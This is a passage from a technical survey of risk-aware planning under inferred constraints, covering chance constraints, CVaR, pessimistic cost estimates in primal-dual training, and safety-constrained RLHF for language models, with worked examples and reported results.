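In 2020, after finding that often no plan is safe under every possible constraint, Chou and colleagues built a planner that selects the constraint hypotheses and the path together. As in their earlier work, they keep only obstacles that make the demonstrations locally optimal. Each candidate obstacle is a list of numbers, such as the positions of its sides, so it corresponds to a point in a parameter space. The method finds the largest box in this space in which every point is consistent with the demonstrations, removes it, and repeats until no such box is left. They prove that, for obstacles made of rectangular blocks, this search ends after finitely many rounds and finds every consistent constraint.

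The planner then looks for a path together with a few non-overlapping boxes of parameters. The path must be safe for every obstacle in those boxes, and the boxes must contain at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. With a uniform prior, a box's probability is its share of the total volume, so the planner can calculate the risk exactly.

Suppose an obstacle's width is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 7 metres, and its height, independently, anywhere from 1 to 3 metres. A drone avoids 90 per cent of these obstacles if it flies over at 2.8 metres, whatever their width, or goes round at 6.5 metres, whatever their height. The two routes are safe under different sets of hypotheses, and the planner can take whichever is shorter. Any path it finds meets the chance constraint, but it may miss a better one because the ideal set of hypotheses may not fit into a few boxes.

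In one test, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle. A single demonstration left both the obstacle's size and the maximum safe thrust uncertain. No path could satisfy every possible constraint within the time limit, so the planner looked for the path with the lowest risk instead of meeting a preset δ. Its first plan passed above all the possible obstacles but needed a thrust that might be too high, and it was safe for 69.1 per cent of the possible constraints. After each violation, the quadrotor updated its posterior and switched to a new plan.

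| Planner | Average violations before reaching the goal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses hypotheses with the path | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Satisfies sampled constraints | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Optimistic | 9.10 | 4.65 |

The optimistic planner avoided only what was certainly forbidden, plus a small buffer. The sampling planner, based on the method of Grammatico and colleagues, added random constraints until no path could satisfy them all, then used the last feasible path. That procedure lacks the usual scenario guarantee, so the result is not evidence against the scenario approach in cases where enough samples can be satisfied. The result does show that when a planner cannot satisfy every hypothesis, it helps to choose which ones to satisfy.

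The calculated risks were also accurate. The first four backup plans covered 54.9, 56.3, 73.9 and 98.0 per cent of the constraints that were still possible when the quadrotor switched to them. Together with the 69.1 per cent for the first plan, these figures imply about 0.53 violations per trip, close to the measured 0.54, and the full distribution over 500,000 trials also matched the calculation. The trials drew the true constraint from the planner's own posterior, so they confirm the calculation but do not measure how often a real obstacle would fall outside that posterior.

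In another test, a quadrotor with a two-metre sensing range had to cross a maze containing five partly known obstacles. The planner minimised the ratio of control effort to the probability of safety instead of using a fixed δ. It reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a guaranteed-safe planner, which satisfied every possible constraint, and 5.51 for an optimistic one. The guaranteed-safe planner took a long detour every time, and the optimistic planner often flew into a probable dead end and had to turn back. Additional rules ensured that the quadrotor could see any doubtful region and brake before reaching it, so a wrong guess led to a change of route instead of a crash. This makes the maze a favourable setting for accepting risk.

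A robot arm reaching around a shelf hit a box that was not in its model. No single block was consistent with both the demonstrations and the contact, so the method added a second block to its model and replanned. The arm completed the task after 8.19 radians of joint movement, while an optimistic planner needed 143.31. Such a contradiction can show that the true constraint lies outside the posterior, but here it appeared only after the collision. The update was also slow because the arm could not sense which part of it had made contact, and Chou and colleagues report that processing one such contact takes 30 minutes. Each new plan has its own risk, so limiting the risk of every plan to δ does not by itself cap the risk of the whole task.

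### Calculating the risk of a whole path

Describing a tree with boxes takes many of them, and the time needed to infer the boxes grows exponentially with their number. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) therefore avoids assuming a fixed shape and represents the constraint as an unknown function g that is positive in forbidden places and zero or negative in safe ones. The posterior over g is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian.

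The demonstrations provide two kinds of data. Where the known limits cannot explain a detour, the demonstrator must have been touching the boundary, so g is zero there. The direction a shorter path would have taken shows which way the boundary faces. The Gaussian process fits both, and its uncertainty grows with distance from these points.

The planner grows a tree of possible movements from the starting position. Before adding a point, it calculates the joint probability that g is at most zero at every step of the path from the root to that point, and it adds the point only if this probability is at least 1 − δ. Checking each step separately would not be enough, because the probability for the whole path also depends on how the steps are correlated. If a path has 50 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the whole path is safe with probability 0.99 when the steps are always either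 all safe or all unsafe, but only 0.61 when they are independent. The Gaussian process supplies the correlations between steps, so the planner does not have to assume either extreme or set a separate risk limit for each step.

When plans were required to avoid the true obstacles with a probability of 0.9, all five shown for a simulated car and all six for a quadrotor near a tree did so. Eleven successes are too few to show whether the real rate is 90 per cent, particularly since each group of plans was tested against only one true constraint.

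A separate accuracy test covered many more states. A state was classified as safe only if the mean of g plus a chosen number of standard deviations was at most zero. Each cell below shows the percentage of states wrongly classified as safe, then the percentage wrongly classified as unsafe.

| Task | No margin | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations | 2.33 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
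| Wiping a cup | 0.004 / 0.022 | 0.000 / 1.294 | 0.000 / 3.532 | 0.000 / 4.684 |
| Car on hills | 1.741 / 0.424 | 0.319 / 58.761 | 0.071 / 64.807 | 0.042 / 66.305 |
| Quadrotor, boxes | 3.230 / 1.648 | 0.462 / 81.146 | 0.189 / 86.641 | 0.138 / 87.190 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.593 / 0.729 | 0.057 / 11.108 | 0.004 / 31.412 | 0.000 / 37.773 |
| Robot arm | 1.403 / 0.658 | 0.163 / 57.294 | 0.012 / 70.644 | 0.003 / 73.490 |

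For the car, raising the margin from 0 to 2.33 standard deviations cut the share of states wrongly called safe from 1.741 to 0.042 per cent, but increased the share wrongly called unsafe from 0.424 to 66.305 per cent. Most of that increase came with the first standard deviation. Far from the demonstrations, the posterior is so uncertain that even a modest margin rules out large areas, and a larger one excludes little more. In the cup task, where the demonstrations ran along the inside and outside of the cup, a margin of 2.33 standard deviations wrongly excluded less than 5 per cent of states.

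How much a low risk level restricts the robot thus depends heavily on where the demonstrations went, which Qiu and colleagues (2025) sought to control. Chou and colleagues see some benefit in a planner that stays near the demonstrations, but acknowledge that it may restrict the robot needlessly. Knowing the form of the constraint also helps. An earlier method made no errors in the box task, where it was told there were exactly two boxes. On the tree, for which it used six boxes, it misclassified 14.867 per cent of states as safe.

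### When the size of a violation matters

The main objection to chance constraints is that they limit the probability of a violation regardless of its severity. At δ = 0.10 the robot takes Medium, which costs 12 under C and D, and would still take it if that cost were 1,200. It rejects Short, which costs only 4 when it fails, because Short fails more often. The risk-neutral rule would account for the increase to 1,200, which would raise Medium's mean cost to 60.

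The rule can even favour severe violations over mild ones, because it limits the probability of exceeding the cap but not the size of the excess. Suppose the robot had another route with a reward of 7.9 and a cost of 1.1 under C and D, just over the cap. This route and Medium would both have a violation probability of 0.05, so the robot would choose Medium for an extra 0.1 of reward, even though its cost would be 12 instead of 1.1 if C or D were true.

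Limiting only the probability of a violation, regardless of its size, may be acceptable for some prohibitions. If a surgical robot must not cut a particular nerve, or a vehicle must not enter a closed zone, the designer may regard any breach as a complete failure. Then only the probability of a breach is left to control. Adding up degrees of violation would require a scale that the prohibition does not have, and a planner that used one might accept a more probable breach because it was rated as smaller.

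This defence works only if all the breaches under one risk level are about equally bad. A robot that might scrape a wall or hit a person should not count both against the same 10 per cent limit. The designer can give the two prohibitions separate risk levels, with a much lower one for hitting a person. That is harder when the harm varies continuously, as it does with collision speed or drug dose. A cap on speed or dose separates some outcomes that are nearly the same and groups together others that are very different, so the probability of exceeding it is a poor guide to the expected harm.

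## Limiting the average cost in the worst part of the posterior

A planner can take account of severity by limiting the average cost in the worst part of the posterior, a quantity known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For a 10 per cent tail, it ranks the hypotheses by how much the plan would cost under each, keeps the worst tenth of the posterior probability, and averages the cost there. The planner solves

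maximise expected reward subject to CVaR_α( C_h(π) ) ≤ d

where 1 − α is the tail's share of the posterior, so a 10 per cent tail means α = 0.90.

In the delivery example, Short has a cost of 4 under B, C and D, which together have 20 per cent of the posterior probability. The worst 10 per cent of the posterior (the tail) lies within that group, so Short's CVaR is 4. Medium has a cost of 12 with probability 0.05, which makes up half the tail, and a cost of 0 in the other half, so its CVaR is 6. Long has a cost of 2 with probability 0.01, which is a tenth of the tail, so its CVaR is 0.2. Only Long and Wait have a CVaR below the cap of 1, and the robot takes Long for a reward of 5.

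Medium is less likely than Short to break the limit, but it now ranks below Short because its violation is three times as large. The route with a reward of 7.9 and a cost of 1.1 under C and D has a CVaR of only 0.55, so the robot would now take it.

The same percentage means different things under the two rules:

| Choice | Permitted probability of violation (chance constraint) | Tail fraction (CVaR) |
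|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% or more | 80% or more |
| Medium | 5% to just under 20% | 60% to just under 80% |
| Long | 1% to just under 5% | 2% to just under 60% |
| Wait | Under 1% | Under 2% |

With a tail of 100 per cent, CVaR is the mean cost and the rule is risk-neutral. As the tail shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the highest cost under any hypothesis with positive probability, and the rule becomes worst-case planning.

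### The formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate CVaR without first finding the tail:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)₊] / (1 − α) }

Here C is the uncertain cost, E is the average over the posterior, and (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is a point where the tail begins, and the second term adds the tail's average excess over η. For Medium the best η is 0, which gives 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. For Short the best η is 4, and no hypothesis gives a higher cost, so the second term is 0 and the total is 4.

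Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a continuous distribution, for which CVaR is the average of all costs at or above the α quantile. That average is not CVaR for a short list of hypotheses. Medium's 90 per cent quantile is 0, so averaging every cost at or above it gives 0.6, while averaging only the costs above it gives 12. The formula gives 6 because it includes just enough of the zero-cost probability to make up the worst 10 per cent. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives CVaR's properties for such discrete distributions, which also arise whenever a planner works from samples.

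### A stricter substitute for the chance constraint

Any plan that meets the CVaR limit breaks the true constraint with probability at most 1 − α. To see why, take the η that attains the minimum. The limit then says that

E[(C − η)₊] ≤ (1 − α)(d − η)

The left side cannot be negative, so η is at most d. If η equals d, the left side is 0 and the cost exceeds the cap with probability zero. If η is below d, the ratio (C − η)₊ / (d − η) is never negative and is above 1 whenever C exceeds d. Its average is therefore at least the probability of violation:

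Pr(C > d) ≤ E[(C − η)₊] / (d − η) ≤ 1 − α

A chance constraint averages a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the cap. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) derive CVaR by replacing this step with a convex function that lies above it. They show that the hinge shape in the CVaR formula gives the tightest bound of this type.

Meeting the chance constraint does not guarantee meeting the CVaR constraint. Medium meets the chance constraint at δ = 0.10, but its CVaR is six times the cap, so the CVaR constraint rules it out. A designer who cares only about the probability of a breach would regard this as wasted reward.

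In return, the planner gains convexity. The two corridors described earlier each met the chance constraint, but choosing between them by coin toss did not. At a 10 per cent tail, each corridor has a CVaR of 4, while the coin toss has a CVaR of 2. Mixing two policies never gives a CVaR above the weighted average of theirs, so if both policies meet the CVaR limit, any mixture of them does too. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) replaces chance constraints with CVaR for this reason, and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the CVaR exceeds its limit.

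In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) bound the probability of excessive cost using only the cost's mean and variance. The bound is smooth, and they report that it stays stable when the permitted probability is small and costs are frequent. It is also more cautious than CVaR. At δ = 0.10, Cantelli's inequality adds three standard deviations to the posterior mean, which gives about 8.4 for Medium and 0.62 for Long, compared with CVaRs of 6 and 0.2.

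### A linear program with sampled cost functions

Suppose the planner draws N cost functions, c₁ to c_N, from the posterior. It keeps the objective and the flow equations of the worst-case linear program, and replaces the separate cost limits with

uᵢ ≥ Σ ρ(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ) − η and uᵢ ≥ 0, for i = 1, …, N

η + Σᵢ uᵢ / ((1 − α) N) ≤ d

The auxiliary variable uᵢ measures how far the plan's cost under sample i exceeds η. The solver chooses ρ, η and all the uᵢ together. All the expressions are linear and all the variables are continuous, so the running time grows only polynomially with the number of samples, whereas the exact chance constraint needs a binary variable for each hypothesis.

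Rockafellar and Uryasev used one auxiliary variable per sample to choose investment portfolios. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) combined this technique with occupancy measures for an agent unsure of its reward. The program above applies the same combination to costs. The linear program can't be used when states are continuous or the dynamics are unknown. For those cases, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) optimises a related objective by gradient steps.

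If the delivery robot may randomise, the best plan under the exact posterior takes Short about 21 per cent of the time and Long otherwise. Its expected reward is 6.05, compared with 8.5 under the exact chance constraint. This plan's expected cost exceeds the cap only under D, so its probability of violation is 0.01, well below the permitted 0.10.

A smaller tail requires more samples, because only the samples in the tail determine its average. With 30 samples, a 10 per cent tail contains three. There is a 21 per cent chance that none of the 30 is C or D, in which case Medium appears to have no cost and the robot will usually take it. With 100 samples that chance falls to 0.6 per cent, but the estimate of Medium's CVaR still has a standard error of about 2.6. Reducing the error to 0.26 takes 10,000 samples.

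Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove a general version for independent samples. The main term of their error bound shrinks as the square root of the product of the sample size and the tail fraction grows, so a 1 per cent tail needs about ten times as many draws as a 10 per cent tail for the same precision. The bound also grows when the learner fits its choice more closely to the sample. A planner that searches many policies tends to find one whose tail cost is understated by the draws, so it should check the chosen plan on fresh draws. Posterior samplers based on Markov chains produce correlated draws, so the planner needs more of them.

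### Tails over hypotheses and tails over episodes

Most risk-constrained reinforcement learning applies CVaR to randomness in the environment. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, limits the average cost in the worst fraction of episodes, using a cost function that the designers wrote. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) adds random noise to the agent's actions because its simulator is otherwise deterministic, which would leave no risk to manage.

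Either version of CVaR can be much larger than the other. If the robot plans with hypothesis A alone, Short's CVaR over episodes is 0 at any tail fraction, although its CVaR over the worst tenth of the posterior is 4. A plan that incurs a cost of 40 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest, whichever hypothesis is true, has a CVaR of 4 over hypotheses but 40 over the worst tenth of episodes.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defines a "Bayesian epistemic CVaR" that averages returns over chance within each model of the environment, then averages the results over the worst tail of models. Replacing models with constraint hypotheses and returns with costs gives the rule in this section. In the paper's option-pricing experiment, the policy trained with this measure was overly cautious.

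*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a single CVaR of the return to account for both the unknown environment and its random transitions. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) trains an ensemble of predictors, calculates the CVaR of predicted risk under each, and requires the highest of these values to stay below a threshold. It therefore uses a tail average for chance and the worst case for uncertainty about the model.

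### Separate treatments in constraint inference

In 2024, Xu and Liu built a method that infers a constraint from demonstrations. To handle aleatoric uncertainty, it learns the whole distribution of accumulated cost and limits the CVaR of that cost over random trajectories, not over constraint hypotheses. It tries to reduce epistemic uncertainty about the constraint before the agent plans. To do this, it trains a generator to produce extra trajectories that resemble either the expert's or the learner's, and adds them to the data for the constraint model.

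They tested it in three grid worlds where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own. Each cell below gives the share of runs that broke the constraint, first with a replacement probability of 0.01 and then with 0.001.

| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate, average cost limited | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.63 / 0.73 |
| Distribution over constraints, average cost limited | 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
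| Xu and Liu's method | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.34 / 0.38 |

The new method had the fewest violations in all six comparisons, but it still broke the constraint in over a third of runs in the hardest grid. Making random actions ten times rarer barely changed its results, so they probably cause few of the remaining violations. Errors in the inferred constraint or the learned policy are more likely causes. The generator learns from trajectories the agent already has, so it can smooth the cost model but cannot show what lies behind an obstacle that no demonstrator walked around.

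Xu and Liu also tested the CVaR component alone by giving agents the true constraint in simulated locomotion tasks with random dynamics. Limiting CVaR instead of average cost reduced violations in most cases, though it sometimes made agents too cautious to earn much reward.

### Stochastic dominance for language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores responses with a reward model learned from people's preferences. A variant called Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model for harmfulness and caps the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this cap with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

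Their condition is based on first-order stochastic dominance. Let Q_π(q) be the cost at quantile q for the new policy, and Q_ref(q) the same for a reference policy, here the model before reinforcement learning. The new policy is safer in this sense if Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) at every q, from its mildest responses to its worst. Training instead enforces a softer requirement:

∫ w(q) (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

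The integral adds up the improvements from q = 0 to q = 1, with weights w(q) that the designer chooses. Equal weights give the mean, and weights of zero below α and 1/(1 − α) above it give CVaR. Other weights that rise towards the worst quantiles give other members of the same family, called spectral risk measures.

The requirement guarantees a reduction of κ in the chosen measure only if no weighted quantile gets worse, because the integral counts only improvements. Suppose the reference always has a cost of 5, and a new policy has a cost of −15 on half its responses and 25 on the rest. With equal weights the measured improvement is 10, which satisfies the requirement for κ = 10, but the average cost is still 5 and the cost in the worst half has risen from 5 to 25. Chittepu and colleagues state the condition that no weighted quantile gets worse, and report that deteriorations typically approach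 zero as training converges.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on the BeaverTails preference data with κ = 10, and gave Safe RLHF an equivalent cap. They used the learned cost model to measure safety on BeaverTails test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to compare the harmfulness of pairs of responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The results are averages over three training runs.

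| Training method | Safe responses on BeaverTails | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5 / 20.4 / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| CVaR weights, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |
| Exponential weights | 96% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |
| Power weights | 96% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% |
| Wang weights | 96% | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% |
| Linear weights | 94% | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% |
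| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| One quantile (value-at-risk) | 88% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% |

Two of the seven dominance-trained variants produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues describe the dominance-trained models as consistently safer. The evidence is better for weights that emphasise the tail, but the CVaR variant's lead on HarmBench is still smaller than the variation between training runs. The advantage is clearer with the power weights. On BeaverTails, the CVaR variant had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and the reward model rated its responses as less helpful.

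None of these variants accounts for uncertainty in the cost model itself. There is one learned cost model, and the cost distribution comes entirely from varying prompts and responses. If that model assigns a low cost to a harmful kind of response, those responses never enter the tail. The BeaverTails scores cannot reveal this error because the same model produces them, although the separate judge on HarmBench provides a partial check. Covering this uncertainty would require several cost models or a distribution over costs for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a probability distribution for rewards in place of a single score.

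### When costs have no meaningful scale

CVaR averages costs, so it treats a cost of 12 as three times as bad as a cost of 4. Demonstrations often don't reveal such ratios. If a demonstrator never enters a forbidden zone, the behaviour looks the same whether entering would cause a scratch or a death.

Learned cost functions can also measure the probability of a violation rather than its severity. Xu and Liu define the cost of an action as one minus the estimated probability that the action is permissible, so a cost of 0.9 means the action is probably forbidden but does not indicate how much harm it would do.

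Chittepu and colleagues fit costs to pairwise comparisons, using a model in which the difference between two costs determines how often people judge one response more harmful. A difference of 2.2 corresponds to 90 per cent agreement, which people might reach as easily over a trivial but obvious fault as over a grave one. The comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every cost for one prompt would fit them equally well. But the tail pools costs from all prompts, so these constants could change it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a related fault: such models can score a safe response as unsafe merely because it is slightly more harmful than another safe response. Full stochastic dominance would still hold if the cost scale were changed in any way that preserved the order of costs, but the softer requirement might not, since κ is an amount of cost.

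A designer who has no scale for how bad a violation is could assign a cost of 1 to any plan that breaks the constraint and 0 to any other. If a plan breaks the constraint with probability q, its CVaR at a 10 per cent tail is q / 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Capping the CVaR at 0.5 requires q to be at most 0.05, so the rule is again a chance constraint. A cap of 0 forbids any plan with a nonzero probability of violation, whatever the tail fraction.

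A rough scale may still be enough to make a particular choice. In the delivery example, the robot rejects Short if its violation cost is above the cap of 1, and Medium if its violation cost is above 2. The figure of 12 could be wrong by a factor of five without changing the decision to take Long. The ranking of the two rejected routes is less certain, because Medium has the higher CVaR only if its violation cost is more than twice Short's.

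Some constraints, such as limits on fuel or mechanical load, have a usable scale. For others, the designer can ask people how much worse one outcome is than another, as Papadimitriou and Brown did with their ranked groups.

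## Training against a deliberately high estimate of cost

A linear program over occupancy measures needs a list of states, so it cannot train a language model or a robot that steers by camera. Designers usually train such agents with a primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty weight on cost. They can make the agent cautious by giving the method a deliberately high estimate of cost.

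### The two updates

Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy, C(π) its expected cost, and λ the price of one unit of cost. Each round of training consists of two steps:

policy update: change π to increase R(π) − λ C(π)

price update: λ ← max(0, λ + b (C(π) − d))

Here b is a step size. While λ is fixed, the policy update is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so any standard algorithm works. The update to λ raises it when the policy exceeds the cap d and lowers it when the policy is below the cap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. The designer sets d and training finds λ, whereas with a fixed penalty the designer must choose the right λ in advance.

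In practice, C(π) is an estimate, and its errors do not cancel out because a policy penalised for estimated cost moves towards actions with low estimates, including those that are low by mistake. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 1, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.23 on average. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a standard primal-dual algorithm that reuses old data severely underestimated cost and satisfied constraints poorly. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists this as a weakness of most such methods.

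The 2024 paper replaces C(π) in the training objective with an upper estimate:

C⁺(π) = mean cost + k × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation in the cost estimate come from several cost-predicting networks. A planner with a posterior over constraints can instead compute them from the values of C_h(π) across its hypotheses, and k is then the risk level.

In the delivery example, the standard deviations are 1.6 for Short, 2.6 for Medium and 0.2 for Long. With k = 1, the upper estimates are 2.4, 3.2 and 0.22. Only Long and Wait are below the cap of 1, so the best permitted choice is Long, for a reward of 5.

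### What the margin does to the price

With k = 0, every option is below the cap, so a penalty weight that starts at 0 stays there and the robot takes Short. With k = 1 and a step size of 1, Short exceeds the cap by 1.4, so the weight rises to 1.4 and then 2.8. At 2.8, Long scores 4.4 and Short scores 3.3, so the robot switches to Long. Long is well below the cap, so the weight falls to 2.0 and the robot goes back to Short.

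Training never settles. The penalty weight cycles around 2.3, where the two routes score equally, and training chooses Short in about 36 per cent of rounds. The upper estimates average 1 over the cycle, but Short exceeds the cap every time it is chosen. A robot that must choose one route cannot use this average, so the designer has to keep the best route that met the cap.

Larger systems have a similar problem. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees for primal-dual RLHF cover only the average over training, not each policy along the way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the last policy converges.

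The margin protects the agent only if it is also used to update the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost in the policy objective. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five cost critics, networks that predict future cost, and adds a penalty for disagreement among them to that objective. The multiplier scales both the predicted cost and this penalty, but BCPPO updates it using only the observed mean cost. If the mean stays below the cap for long enough, the multiplier falls to 0 and the penalty disappears. Under this scheme the delivery robot would take Short however uncertain its cost was.

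### Where the spread comes from

The easiest way to get a deliberately high estimate of cost is to use the disagreement within an ensemble. Hou and colleagues start five critics from different random weights and train each on a different random selection of the data. But all five learn to match the same target, which includes a single network's forecast of later costs, so an error in that forecast may not make the critics disagree. Hou and colleagues state that their penalty is neither a tail probability nor an error bound.

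BCPPO was compared with six other methods on five simulated navigation and locomotion tasks. In one task, it matched or beat all of them on both average reward and average CVaR. In each of the other four, at least one method did better on one of these measures, but none had both a higher average reward and a lower average CVaR. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the mean plus k standard deviations for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, and accepts that this leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes the highest of four critics' estimates and calls this a heuristic.

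A planner can also get a high cost estimate by sampling models from a posterior. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, an agent that uses camera images to learn a model of how its surroundings will change. LAMBDA draws several versions of this model from an approximate posterior, simulates the policy in each, and trains on the highest estimated reward and the highest estimated cost. The high reward estimate encourages the agent to explore, while the high cost estimate discourages it from acting dangerously.

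LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison that met the cost limit in all six tasks of a standard simulated benchmark, although in one of them it never learned to push a box to its goal. A version that averaged over five sampled models was less safe and earned less reward. The uncertainty in LAMBDA is about dynamics. It receives a cost signal at every step, so it can learn what is costly from experience, whereas an agent that infers its constraint from demonstrations may never receive one.

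The same sampling method would work for constraint hypotheses, although five draws from the delivery robot's posterior would include neither C nor D 77 per cent of the time. Drawing five new hypotheses at every training step helps. The highest of the five costs averages about 2.7 for both Short and Medium and only 0.1 for Long, so over many steps the penalty would push the robot away from Short and Medium.

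### Margins with a guarantee

Confidence intervals are a third source of spread, and they can support a proof. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that starts without knowing the transitions, rewards or costs of a finite environment. It receives noisy readings of reward and cost over K episodes of H steps each. After N visits to a state-action pair at a given step, the basic error margin is

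β = √(Z / N)

where Z grows slowly with the size of the problem and the required confidence. The agent adds a multiple of β to its reward estimates and (1 + H|S|)β to its cost estimates, where |S| is the number of states. It begins with a policy already known to be safe. Once it has enough data, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the cap.

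With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the agent's policy then stays within the cap in every episode, though the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it. The total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows roughly as √K over K episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Their other algorithm is primal-dual and does not need a known safe policy, only the knowledge that one exists and what it costs. It adds one margin ε to the total cost:

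λ ← max(0, λ + estimated cost + ε − d)

The margin, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, makes the penalty on cost rise faster. It is the only source of caution, because the cost estimate is deliberately low. Total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. However, safe episodes offset unsafe ones in this total, so one episode that exceeds the cap by 3 and three that are each 1 below it add up to zero.

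Margins large enough for the zero-violation proof are rarely practical. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.10, Z is about 27, and even a state-action pair visited in every episode has a cost margin of about 52, although no true cost can exceed 1 per step. The agent would never leave its initial safe policy. Nearly all of this margin is due to the unknown dynamics. If the dynamics were known and only the costs were uncertain, the multiplier would be 1 instead of 1,001, and 2,700 readings per pair would bring the margin down to 0.1. But each reading has to reveal a cost, so an agent with an inferred constraint would need someone to judge its behaviour 2,700 times for every pair.

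### A margin at every step or on the total

A designer can add a margin to the cost of each state and action, as in the zero-violation algorithm, or a single margin to the total. For the same k, margins at every step are at least as cautious, because

σ( Σ ρ(s, a) c_h(s, a) ) ≤ Σ ρ(s, a) σ( c_h(s, a) )

where σ is the standard deviation over hypotheses. The two sides are equal only when all the uncertain costs rise and fall together.

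Adding a margin to each part of a plan can give a much higher estimate than adding one margin to the total, as in the earlier example of two rooms, one of which has a delicate floor. If each room is equally likely to be the delicate one, each has a mean cost of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With k = 1, separate margins give an upper estimate of 2 for the trip. But the total is 1 whichever room is delicate, so its standard deviation is 0 and its upper estimate is 1, which meets the cap. The estimates also differ when errors are independent. If each of 100 steps has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 1, but the separate standard deviations add up to 10.

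Margins at every step are popular because they are easy to compute. The planner changes the cost function once and then uses an ordinary solver, without tracking how the errors are correlated. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use them for uncertain dynamics in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Calculating the worst total cost over every plausible model is intractable, so they add an uncertainty penalty at each step and prove that the resulting total is an upper bound on that worst cost. The penalty in their proof is proportional to γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 for a discount factor of 0.99.

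### A held-out test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combine an inflated cost with a statistical test. Like Safe RLHF, their method, HC-RLHF, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set, and trains the language model on the first set to earn a high reward subject to

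average cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where τ is the cap. The standard deviation here measures how much the cost varies from one response to another under a single cost model. K(δ) depends on the required confidence and shrinks as the number of sampled responses grows, because a larger sample gives a more precise average. The method also enlarges K(δ), since a model that has gone through many rounds of training on the same prompts will tend to look safer on them than it is. A primal-dual method then adjusts the price.

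The trained model then answers test prompts that were not used in training. The cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the cap, the method returns the trained model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model. The guarantee comes from this test, so it still holds if K(δ) is chosen poorly, though the training may be wasted.

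Under the theorem, the probability that the method returns a model with expected cost above τ is at most δ. This holds if the average cost in the test is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Returning no model counts as safe, so at δ = 0.10 the method could reject 90 of 100 candidates and return the other ten, all unsafe, without breaking the guarantee.

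The bound also covers only the average cost. With 4,000 test responses, the t-test adds about 0.02 standard deviations to that average, so if costs were normally distributed, a model could pass with 49 per cent of its responses above the cap.

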